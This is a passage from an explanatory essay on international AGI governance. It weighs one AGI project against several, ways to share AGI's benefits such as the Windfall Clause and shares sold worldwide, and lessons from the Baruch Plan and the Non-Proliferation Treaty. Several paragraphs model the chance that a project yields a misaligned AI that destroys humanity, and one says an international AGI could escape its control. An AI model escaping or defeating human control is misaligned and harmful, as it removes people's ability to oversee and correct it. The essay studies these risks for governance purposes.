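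A merger would reduce racing among Western companies, but regulation could do some of that too. Competition also sometimes encourages companies to publish safety research or examine each other's systems. A merger could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling Western chips might increase the American lead, giving the project more time to stop and test its AI. But China might merge its own projects in response, and politicians who had created a single project to beat China would find it hard to slow down.

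The effect of having a single project on security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect them, but it would be a more tempting target. One reader of the post imagined a spy with a 50% chance of stealing from a single project. With three projects, the spy might have to divide its efforts and have only a 33% chance against each, but the chance of at least one theft would rise to 70%.

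The same reader thought the post had missed the most important argument for a single project, which is that each AGI project is like drawing a ball from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. If destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, one misaligned AI could be fatal, and an aligned AI that arrived three months earlier might not help. The world should therefore run as few AGI projects as possible and use any aligned AI it gets to make later projects safer.

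One of the post's authors answered that one good project might instead save everyone by finding and sharing a way to align AI, or by proving that the usual training methods are dangerous, which would leave the others with no excuse. The reader doubted that companies would give away such valuable secrets, and later pointed out that customers had kept using capable models that lied to them. Another reader was more afraid of a single misaligned AI with no rivals than of one surrounded by powerful aligned AIs.

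Suppose, for illustration, that each project has an independent 5% chance of producing a misaligned AI that destroys humanity. The risk is then 5% with one project and about 14% with three. If a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, three projects are better than one only if they reduce the chance of dictatorship by more than about 9 percentage points. Racing between projects would raise each one's 5% risk and strengthen the case for a single project. If all three used the same alignment methods, they would tend to fail together, so the extra projects would add less risk.

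Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain why they worry more about concentrated power. Someone who put that risk at 50% would probably want as few projects as possible, or none. In a later exchange under the post, the side that favoured several projects had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

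The post also suggests compromises. A single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then let competing companies adapt its models and sell them. Or several companies could build AGI but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Regulators could also stop a leader from pulling too far ahead by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Somebody would still have to enforce these rules against a very powerful company, but its rivals would at least have the expertise to notice cheating.

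### Who has the right to control AGI?

*Alignment is not enough* argues that even if Onus stays good, it should hold control only temporarily and then hand it to a more legitimate public body. Onus's leaders answer to shareholders, whom nobody elected to represent humanity. Ideally, the public body would be something like a global liberal democracy, but the council of states is more realistic.

The essay says people must plan this body before AGI exists. Persuading powerful states to join could take years, while Onus might be only a few months ahead of its competitors. In the meantime, the US government might find a national security reason to seize the AGI, and getting it back would be very hard. Onus could ask the AGI to design the new institution, but many people would distrust a constitution written by a company's AI. Holding off governments until the institution was ready would probably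 require force or threats of force.

Giving a public body control of AGI has problems too. Voters may elect someone who wants to abuse the technology, and an American agency would have no more right than Onus to decide for Brazilians. Moving AGI from a company to a government could also leave fewer independent centres of power, which Hadshar and Davidson fear. The public body could reduce this conflict by deciding which AIs anyone may train and what those AIs may do, while several companies run them.

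According to the essay, the problem would be less urgent if a company were several years ahead, since there would be time to create a legitimate body. It would also be less urgent if companies added representatives of a wide range of public interests to their boards or committed to a handover plan that outsiders had checked. But a company could still break a published plan. A handover would be more believable if other people held parts of the key before the company finished training its AGI, while it still needed their chips, money and legal permission.

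## What exactly would be shared, and with whom?

A builder could share AGI's profits, control over it, or both. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three main things to share: money, access to AI models, and the resources for building AI. Other proposals add ownership of the company building AGI and a say in its decisions.

| What the builder shares | Who must act | What the recipient can do with it | Can the giver take it back? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
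|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies that donate profits, or governments that tax them | Buy anything that is for sale | It can stop future payments | Not directly |
| Access to models | The company that runs the model | Use the model within the company's rules | Yes, unless it has released the weights | Somewhat, and much more if it releases the weights |
| Resources for building AI | Chip and cloud companies, and governments that control exports | Train or adapt its own models | Cloud computing, yes; chips and know-how, hardly | Yes |
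| Ownership | The company's owners and its home government | Collect dividends, sell the shares and perhaps vote | Only by seizing or diluting the shares | No |
| Decision rights | Whoever controls the project | Influence or block what the builder does | Easily if the right is only advisory | Only if secrets leak |

### Who should benefit?

People who want to share AI's benefits disagree about who should get them. Those who want to reduce poverty would start with the poorest countries. Others would help countries build their own AI instead of renting it, so that those countries control the technology. A government that wants allies, or wants other countries to accept safety rules, would offer benefits to the countries whose cooperation it needs most.

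Workers who lose their jobs to AI also have a claim. If an American company replaces its call centre in Manila with AI, the Filipino staff can't collect American unemployment benefits, and the US government may be the only one that can tax the extra profit. *Democratising AI* (2023) extends this claim to everyone whose work went into the training data, which took centuries of human effort to produce.

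The bargain needs to satisfy countries that could otherwise build AGI themselves, and most of these are not among the poorest. A fund that greatly helped Ethiopia might not change what China does.

### Money, access or the means to build

Money is the most flexible thing to share. A government could spend it on computers, roads or pensions, or pass it on to its citizens. But rich countries have a poor record of giving it away. The UN asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, and Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that in 2023. Money also buys only what somebody is willing to sell, so if the builder won't sell its best AI to Brazil, Brazil can't buy it, however much money it receives.

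Access can mean using a chatbot, connecting software to a model on a company's servers, or downloading the model's weights and running it independently. Even a chatbot can be expensive. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month everywhere, so a year's subscription came to at least a fifth of average annual income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, although customers elsewhere might disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, so cheaper subscriptions wouldn't help them.

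A company can cut off access to its model at once. Suppose a country runs its hospitals, schools and tax office on an American model. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country like the United States could then threaten to withdraw the model unless the other government changed its policies. Releasing the weights removes that threat because nobody can recall them, even from someone who uses them to develop a weapon.

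The resources for building AI are chips, data, skilled people and knowledge of training methods. Sharing them would do the most for a country's independence, but the country needs all of them. A data centre is of little use without engineers, and in 2022 only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India reportedly stayed there. These resources are also the riskiest to share, because the recipient could train a dangerous model.

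Cloud computing is safer to share than chips because the provider can check what kind of work its customers are doing and cut off anyone who is training a forbidden model. But a country that accepts this monitoring still depends on a foreign company, which it wanted to avoid.

Sharing schemes might be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues point out that AI prices have fallen quickly and that most of the world can download free models close to the frontier. But the bargain would weaken this argument, because countries that stopped training frontier models would also stop releasing them, and everyone else would depend more on what the builder chose to share.

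### The Windfall Clause

The most precise plan for sharing money is the Windfall Clause. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reach a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. The rates would rise in bands, like income tax:

| Band of annual profit, as a share of world output | Part of the profit in that band that the company gives away |
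|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company's profit is 2% of that, or $2 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $100 billion, 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20% of the remaining $1 trillion, which is $200 billion. The total is $209 billion, which is about 10% of its profit and about $26 for each of the world's 8 billion people. A company whose profit was 1% of world output would owe $9 billion, and one whose profit was 5% would owe $809 billion.

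Profits this large would be extraordinary. In 2018, only Saudi Aramco reached even the second band, while Apple's profits equaled about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as an illustration and think a final version might look very different.

The pledge has a low expected cost while a windfall is unlikely. In an earlier paper, also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagine a company with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060. They put the expected cost, discounted to 2019, at about $650 million, although their stated discount rate of 10% gives about $1.1 billion. For comparison, the most generous corporate donor of 2015 gave $447 million in cash.

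The low expected cost also helps make the pledge legal. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts let them make donations that might earn goodwill, and judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax, which would have been an excessive salary for running a company then worth about $100 million. But the options were reasonable when Facebook granted them, because nobody knew the company would do so well.

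Both arguments get weaker as AGI gets closer. If the chance of a windfall rises from 1% to 50%, the expected cost of the same pledge is 50 times higher, and the shorter wait raises it further. A company that tells investors it will soon automate most work can't easily tell them that a pledge to share the proceeds will cost almost nothing.

The clause would also raise much less if several companies shared the market. If five companies each earned 0.9% of world output, they would owe $8 billion each, or $40 billion in total. A single company that earned the combined 4.5% would owe $709 billion. Competition might pass more of the gains on to customers through lower prices, but people who couldn't afford the products would lose most of the fund.

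A company might also try to avoid paying, for example by hiding profits in a subsidiary, so the contract could count the profits of all its subsidiaries. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall, but a company can sign a contract without waiting for a political majority, and governments spend most tax revenue at home. Neither a contract nor a tax would work against a company powerful enough to ignore the courts.

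Somebody would then have to decide how to divide the money. If each of the UN's 193 member states got an equal part of the $209 billion, each would receive about $1.1 billion, which is more than $100,000 per person in Tuvalu and about 75 cents per person in India. If the fund paid the same amount per person instead, China would get about $36 billion, which is unlikely to determine whether it builds AGI. Even in the simplest race between two equal teams, the winner had to give the loser a third of the prize to remove the danger, while the clause would give only a tenth to the whole world.

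### Selling shares to the world

Under Bostrom's Open Global Investment model, people around the world would share in AGI by buying stakes in it, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Some shares could carry far more votes than others. In his example, anyone can buy ordinary shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that have agreed to rules for responsible AI can buy shares with 10 or 1,000 votes.

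The main advantage is that little would have to change. Courts, stock exchanges and investors already know how shares work, whereas a new international organisation might take years to negotiate. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", since many companies in the AI supply chain are already publicly traded. Anthropic has gone public since he wrote that, although its founders kept enough votes to control most decisions. Wide ownership would also give rich and influential people in many countries a reason to defend the company against a government that wanted to seize it.

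The obvious objection is that the poor own very few shares. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion, and it later makes $2 trillion a year in profit and pays it all to shareholders. Someone who invested $1,000 at the start would receive $2,000 a year. Someone who could spare only $10 would receive $20, and most of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would receive nothing. Even those who buy shares might not do this well, because share prices already include the profits that investors expect. If investors already expected AGI, new shareholders would get a more ordinary return.

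Bostrom answers by comparing share ownership with a US government takeover of AGI development, which would leave 95.8% of the world's people with no stake. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, and at 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake.

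This is a good argument against nationalisation, but a weak argument that purchasable shares are enough. Both numbers are close to the maximum, and the poorest half of the world would receive almost nothing directly under either arrangement. Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares on behalf of the poor, and that taxes on the profits would pay for public services. But poor governments have little money to invest, and most of the tax would go to richer ones. Forethought's plan avoids the first problem by giving shares to countries in good standing.

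Bostrom also considers whether dividing the gains carefully would matter if AGI made humanity fantastically rich. If one person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1%, everyone alive today could have 10 solar systems. He doubts this prospect would calm anyone beforehand, because it sounds too unreal to rely on and because people who want more than their rivals won't be satisfied with any fixed number of solar systems.

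The United States could still seize the company or refuse to let it sell its best AI abroad. To make seizure harder, Bostrom suggests treaties, data centres in several countries and a shared off switch. For example, nine countries could each hold a secret key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of the countries kept sending a signal. Any six could then stop the company by staying silent. Bostrom thinks that without stronger guarantees of this kind, foreign investment might make rivals a little less eager to race but wouldn't currently persuade them to give up their own projects.

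### A say in decisions

A country can own shares worth billions and still have no influence over what an AGI does. Dennis and colleagues therefore suggest "sharing governance", which means including poorer countries when governments write the rules for AI. They cite a UN comparison of seven recent international AI initiatives outside the UN. The G7 countries had joined all seven, and 118 countries had joined none.

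Poorer countries want a greater role in writing the rules for AI, according to a Reuters report that Dunya News carried in September as *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). At a conference in Shanghai in July, delegates warned that fragmentation could isolate emerging markets and concentrate advanced computing in rich economies, as Chen (2026) reported in *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*.

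The value of having a say in an AGI project depends on what its holder can stop. If a member of an advisory forum objects to a dangerous launch, the builder can go ahead anyway, whereas a country that holds one of Bostrom's keys can help to shut the project down. The builder would find that power harder to take back, but would also be much more reluctant to grant it.

### What have companies and governments offered so far?

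The best-known commitments are tiny compared with the sums in the Windfall Clause, and several are targets or pledges, not money already spent:

| Commitment | Amount | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund on AI, which the secretary-general called for in February 2026 | $3 billion target | Skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries |
| Current AI, a non-profit launched in 2025 | Over $400 million committed, $2.5 billion sought over five years | A free, public alternative to companies' AI |
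| Microsoft and the technology company G42 in Kenya, 2024 | $1 billion | Digital infrastructure and services, including a centre to support local AI developers |
| US Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million pledged | Training and wider access to AI in developing countries |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | £80 million | AI for economic development in Africa |
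| US Export-Import Bank, January 2020 to September 2023 | Nearly $8 million | Financing for countries buying American AI |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund at a summit in New Delhi in February, saying that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires", according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). In remarks on the UN website, he described the amount as less than 1% of a single technology company's annual revenue. It is about 37 cents for each person on Earth.

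His plans for raising the money are voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* lists several, including bonds that donors would repay later and debt relief for countries that agree to invest in AI skills. The fund could also hold back grants until projects met agreed goals.

Current AI has more definite backing. France put in €100 million, and Google DeepMind, Salesforce and two large American foundations also backed it. It had only just started spending in July, according to *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). Its funders don't expect a financial return, so their money is closer to a gift than the Export-Import Bank's financing, which helps American companies find customers.

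Other promises come with no money. Signatories of the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, drawn up for the UN's COP31 climate talks, want AI that helps with climate change to be "available to all", but the pledge is voluntary and creates no new obligations.

OpenAI's foundation could eventually share far more than any of these, since it owns about 26% of the company. How much of that reaches other countries will depend on what the foundation funds.

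Dennis and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no existing initiative was large or inclusive enough to count as a global benefit-sharing scheme. The newer initiatives in the table are still aimed at development, and none offers a country a share of AGI in return for not building its own.

### Sharing enough without sharing too much

The forms of sharing that are safest for the builder are the least useful to a government that fears it. A bank transfer doesn't help anyone make a biological weapon, but it also doesn't protect a country from one designed by AI. A country worried about being attacked would probably rather have the AI itself, or the chips and knowledge to build one as capable. If the builder agreed, it would lose much of its monopoly, and more people could misuse the technology or make a fatal mistake with it.

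One compromise is to share narrow tools, such as an AI that diagnoses crop diseases. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with these and with basic infrastructure, because both could help people now without much risk. The builder could also offer its general models through its own servers, with limits on what users can do. However, a model good enough at biology to design a vaccine may also help someone design a virus. Each skill the builder removes for safety reduces what the recipient gains by giving up its own programme.

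Defensive technology might be easier to share. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, because everyone benefits from avoiding collisions in space. An AI that repairs security flaws could similarly protect both sides. But the AI must first find the flaws, and a hostile government could use that ability to break into other countries' computers.

Decision rights could give a worried government some protection without giving it the AI. If that government could help shut down the builder's data centres, it would have less need for an AGI of its own. But the builder would have to accept that foreign governments could stop its work, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

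## What did the Baruch Plan offer, and why did it fail?

In September 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a monopoly like the one an AGI builder might one day have. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, proposed a bargain to the cabinet. The Soviet Union would not develop atomic energy, and in return the West would share the peaceful uses of the technology and agree not to use the bomb.

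*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls this idea ill thought-out because it included no safeguards or punishments. Either side could have broken its promise in secret. Over the next nine months, American officials tried to design a version that nobody could break unnoticed.

### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the State Department recruited five consultants to work on the problem. David Lilienthal, who had run a large government power company, chaired the group, which also included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and three business executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official who oversaw it.

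The consultants first tried to make inspection work, but unanimously concluded that it would fail on its own. A reactor that generates electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what its owners intended. A single uranium enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. Good scientists wouldn't want such a dreary job, and the inspectors would soon know less than the people they were watching. Each country would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

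Uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled uranium could control who could build a bomb. The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium. It would run every mine, every enrichment plant and every reactor that made plutonium, and only its scientists could do research on atomic explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be committing a violation, whatever their stated purpose. The authority would also develop new technology, which would attract good scientists and teach them what to look for.

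Countries and companies could do safer work under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power from "denatured" fuel, which contained added isotopes that were supposed to make it useless for bombs. The consultants expected about half of all nuclear power to come from the authority's plants and half from plants using denatured fuel.

The authority would spread its plants around the world. UN guards couldn't stop a country from seizing the plants on its own soil, but its rivals could then seize the plants on theirs, so no country would gain much of a lead. Forethought's plan to divide an AGI project's data centres among its founding members has a similar purpose.

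The report did not say when the United States would stop making bombs. In a covering letter, Acheson's committee left that decision to the American government.

### Baruch's version and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report and changed it.

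Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces Baruch's speech of 14 June. He kept the international authority, but demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself. He saw no time for a long debate, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within a year. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its know-how only after the system of control was working. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch's plan also left uranium mining and refining to private industry, and its first step was a survey of Soviet resources.

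Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed to do things in the opposite order:

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the dangerous work | An international authority | An international authority, but private companies mine and refine uranium | National governments, which promise not to make bombs |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | At a stage to be negotiated | Once the system of control is working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
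| What happens to violators | Other countries get an early warning and respond | Fixed penalties that no country can veto | Each country punishes violations under its own laws |

The two sides made no progress over the next six months. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked the plan at the UN and called Baruch conceited. At the end of December, the commission voted ten to none for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not go ahead without Soviet cooperation, although token debate continued into 1948.

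Both countries had kept working on bombs during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000, including hydrogen bombs, by 1959.

### Why did the talks fail?

The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to begin by giving up something it could never get back. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the talks to a card game in which the Soviet Union held only two cards, its secrecy about how far its scientists had got and about how much uranium it had. Baruch's plan asked it to give up that secrecy before the United States decided whether to continue. If the Americans then walked out, they would still have their bombs and would know much more about Soviet targets.

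This worry was reasonable. Several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a former pacifist, argued for threatening war. But Gromyko's sequence was just as bad for the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs within three months without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building its own.

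A fairer timetable would have helped, but Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that both sides could have accepted. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them which Soviet sites to attack, and letting foreigners travel freely around the Soviet Union might have weakened Stalin's regime.

The veto probably deserves less of the blame, though it got a lot of attention at the time. Wallace, Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann all thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not it vetoed a resolution. Baruch had told the public that the veto was crucial, which made it hard for him to back down. The Soviet Union cared about it because the United States and its allies dominated the UN. One Soviet scientific adviser expected any international authority to be American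 in practice. A compromise on the veto would have removed one source of distrust, but the two sides would still have disagreed about who should disarm first.

Secrecy led the Americans to underestimate what they would lose if the plan failed. From November 1945, General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb. It needed less than four. Two of the government's senior scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but secrecy rules kept them from challenging Groves properly. Groves was confident partly because the United States and its allies were buying up the world's high-grade uranium. That effort was also secret, so few people could check his reasoning.

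An error of this size could ruin a deal even between sincere governments. In Stafford and Trager's model of technology sharing, a leader that is far enough ahead prefers not to share, because the laggard is no threat. An official who believed Groves would have seen little reason to give up a 20-year lead.

It is also doubtful that either government wanted a deal. Historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control, and he was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945. Gromyko said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, though they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. This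 explanation is plausible but hard to test, because historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones.

On the American side, Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch and his advisers preferred no deal to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. Less than three weeks after his speech, the United States began testing atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* gives a more sympathetic reason for keeping the bombs. American soldiers were going home while Soviet troops seemed to threaten eastern Europe, and the bomb made up for having fewer soldiers.

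Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Suppose the talks faced five independent obstacles and had a 50% chance of getting past each one. Their chance of success would have been about 3%, and removing one obstacle would have raised it only to about 6%. The real obstacles were not independent, since distrust made all of them worse. Zaidi and Dafoe think success would have required something drastic, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two countries with equal military power. They also warn that this is a single case, and that a single shock might have changed the outcome.

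### How did such a radical plan become official policy?

The plan got surprisingly far. The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in history and officially offered to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this partly to fear of the technology and partly to the timing. A terrible war had just ended, governments were already setting up new international institutions, and people were willing to consider ideas that would normally have seemed naive.

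The plan's supporters had different motives. Many scientists feared an arms race. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, wanted to keep atomic diplomacy in his department and away from Congress. Some hard-headed nationalists thought negotiating would please the public, and that they could blame the Soviet Union if the talks failed. These nationalists were few but included powerful people, and they gave up quickly. Anyone counting the governments or companies that support an AGI bargain should therefore ask how much each would sacrifice for it.

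Individuals changed their minds too. In December 1944, Stimson wanted the Soviet Union to liberalise in return for atomic information, but by September 1945 he had decided that this was unrealistic and that controlling the bomb was more urgent. He was about to retire, so he risked little by proposing something bold. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials about to leave office may be the best people to approach with idealistic plans.

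The public was just as inconsistent. In September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon build one anyway. There was no single secret to protect, because scientists around the world already knew the basic physics. But support for cooperation fell sharply in February 1946, when newspapers reported that Soviet spies had been after the secret.

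Scientists had more influence over what the plan said than over what happened to it. Oppenheimer taught the other consultants the physics and drafted much of their report. But Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist" after Oppenheimer spoke of having blood on his hands, and kept him away from policymaking. Baruch brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy. Experts who design an AGI treaty could similarly lose influence over it if they have no allies among its negotiators.

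Secrecy confused even the American armed forces. In January 1946, military planners drew up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 196 atomic bombs. At the end of that year, the United States had about seven. But in August 1945 the government had published the Smyth Report, an account of how it made the bomb, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies printed in Russian. Sharing information can improve a government's decisions but also speed up its rival's weapons programme.

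### The smaller bargain that followed

President Eisenhower revived part of the idea in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953. By then the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb, so the United States could no longer offer to give up a monopoly. Eisenhower instead proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and power generation.

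The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 with far less power than the authority proposed in 1946 would have had. It inspects plants that belong to others, but it doesn't own the world's uranium or run its reactors. Lilienthal's consultants had thought that inspection alone would fail.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 turned this into a bargain. It allows nuclear weapons for the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Every other member promises not to get nuclear weapons and accepts IAEA inspections. In return, it gets access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

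The treaty classifies countries by whether they had already tested a bomb, not by whether their governments are good. China qualified as a nuclear-weapon state because Mao Zedong's dictatorship had tested one in 1964, while Sweden and Switzerland, which had both looked into building one, did not qualify. The rights of countries without nuclear-weapon status depend on how they behave. Forethought's "good standing" for countries that don't train frontier models works in much the same way.

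The Non-Proliferation Treaty was much easier to negotiate than the Baruch Plan because the strongest countries did not have to give up anything straight away. It was also less fair, because the promise to disarm has no deadline and countries without the bomb have no good way to enforce it. The number of nuclear warheads in the world has fallen from a peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,000 now, but all five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers still have them. People asked to give up AGI in return for a later share of its benefits could reasonably cite this as a warning.

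### Did the smaller bargain work?

India's case shows how peaceful nuclear aid can help a country make a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised to use both only for peaceful purposes, but the IAEA did not inspect the reactor. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from the reactor, and called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion".

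India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so this was mainly a failure of the looser arrangements that came before the treaty. But the consultants had already warned in 1946 against relying on promises about what a reactor was for.

Countries that exported nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightening their rules. The stricter rules made the technology harder to misuse, but they also limited access to the treaty's benefits. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, which let India buy reactors and fuel while keeping its bombs. The exemption might well have made countries that had given up the bomb to get civilian technology doubt that they had needed to give it up.

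Even so, nuclear weapons have spread much less than people feared. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. More than 60 years later, nine countries have them. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. The United States promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany, so they had less need for bombs of their own. It also put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programmes. For a frightened government, protection from attack was probably worth more than help with reactors. This fits the earlier point about AGI that money can replace lost profits more easily than it can relieve fear.

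The bargain has worked worst with governments that badly wanted a bomb. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member. North Korea joined, cheated, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Inspectors can warn other countries of a danger, but they have no power to stop it, so those countries must decide what to do. Inspectors knew that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the level used in weapons, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

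### How much is AI like uranium?

Inspectors can weigh nuclear material. The IAEA tries to detect the loss of eight kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for a bomb. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, the agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and its rules would cover any cluster as powerful as 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

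Two ordinary AI servers hold 16 such chips and would fit in a cupboard, whereas one of the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in 1946 was half a mile long. A limit on computing power also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with fewer operations. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall every year in the same way.

In one respect, chips might be easier to control than uranium. Groves's attempt to corner the uranium market failed because the Soviet Union found enough ore in the territory it controlled. Advanced chips have to be manufactured, and very few companies can make them. Still, Groves's mistake is a good reason to be wary of any forecast that a rival will stay behind because it lacks one ingredient.

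A more serious difference is that model weights can be copied. If a spy steals eight kilograms of plutonium, the owner may notice that it is missing, but a spy who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. The thief can then make a thousand more copies, and an agreement to destroy the model would achieve little if one survived. The thief would still need chips to run the model, which is another reason to count chips. Knowledge of how to build a bomb also spread easily, but a country that had the plans still needed years to produce the material.

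AI also differs from early nuclear technology in who owns it. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, and uranium had few commercial uses, so an international authority could have taken over the mines without disrupting much of the economy. Private companies develop most AI, and more than a billion people use it. Zaidi and Dafoe list private ownership among the main limits of the nuclear comparison. A treaty on AI would have to bind companies that make money from the technology, and their customers would notice if it took away products they use.

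The consultants' plan also depended on separating peaceful work from dangerous work, and they were too hopeful about this. Other scientists soon criticised their reliance on denatured fuel. On 9 April 1946, 12 days after publishing *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), the Department of State announced that Groves had called together leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturing offered. Baruch warned in his speech that the public had overestimated that safety. But there were some useful physical boundaries between the two kinds of work. A hospital's radioactive tracers can't be used to make a nuclear bomb, and most power reactors use uranium enriched to about 5%, while a weapon normally needs about 90%.

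The boundary is much less clear for general-purpose AI. The system that fixes bugs in a bank's software may also be able to design its own successor, and a data centre that answers customers' questions during the day could train a new model at night. Scher (2025) acknowledges in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that it is hard to tell harmless AI development from the dangerous kind. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by allowing today's AI applications and restricting large training runs whatever their purpose. A ban on all unauthorised uranium mines works the same way, since nobody has to prove what the miners intended.

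International ownership would also solve less of the problem for AGI than for nuclear technology. The consultants thought that dangerous nuclear work would become much safer if an international body did it instead of competing countries. That is probably true of reactors, but an AGI could make its own plans. An international AGI project might prevent a race and make it harder for one country to dominate the rest, but it would still have to solve the alignment problem, because its AGI could escape its control.

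An AI race may also be less likely to level off than a nuclear one. Once a country can survive a nuclear attack and strike back, more bombs add little to its security. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop adding to a country's security. The delegates of 1946 had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but governments may have to negotiate about superintelligence before it has hurt anyone.

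Some differences are more encouraging. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers' interests were less sharply opposed than in 1946, and that the powers knew more about each other. The Soviet Union had to negotiate with a country that already had the bomb, whereas nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. Baruch's hardest problem, getting the leader to disarm, would not arise if governments reached a deal early enough.

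### A "Baruch Plan for AI"

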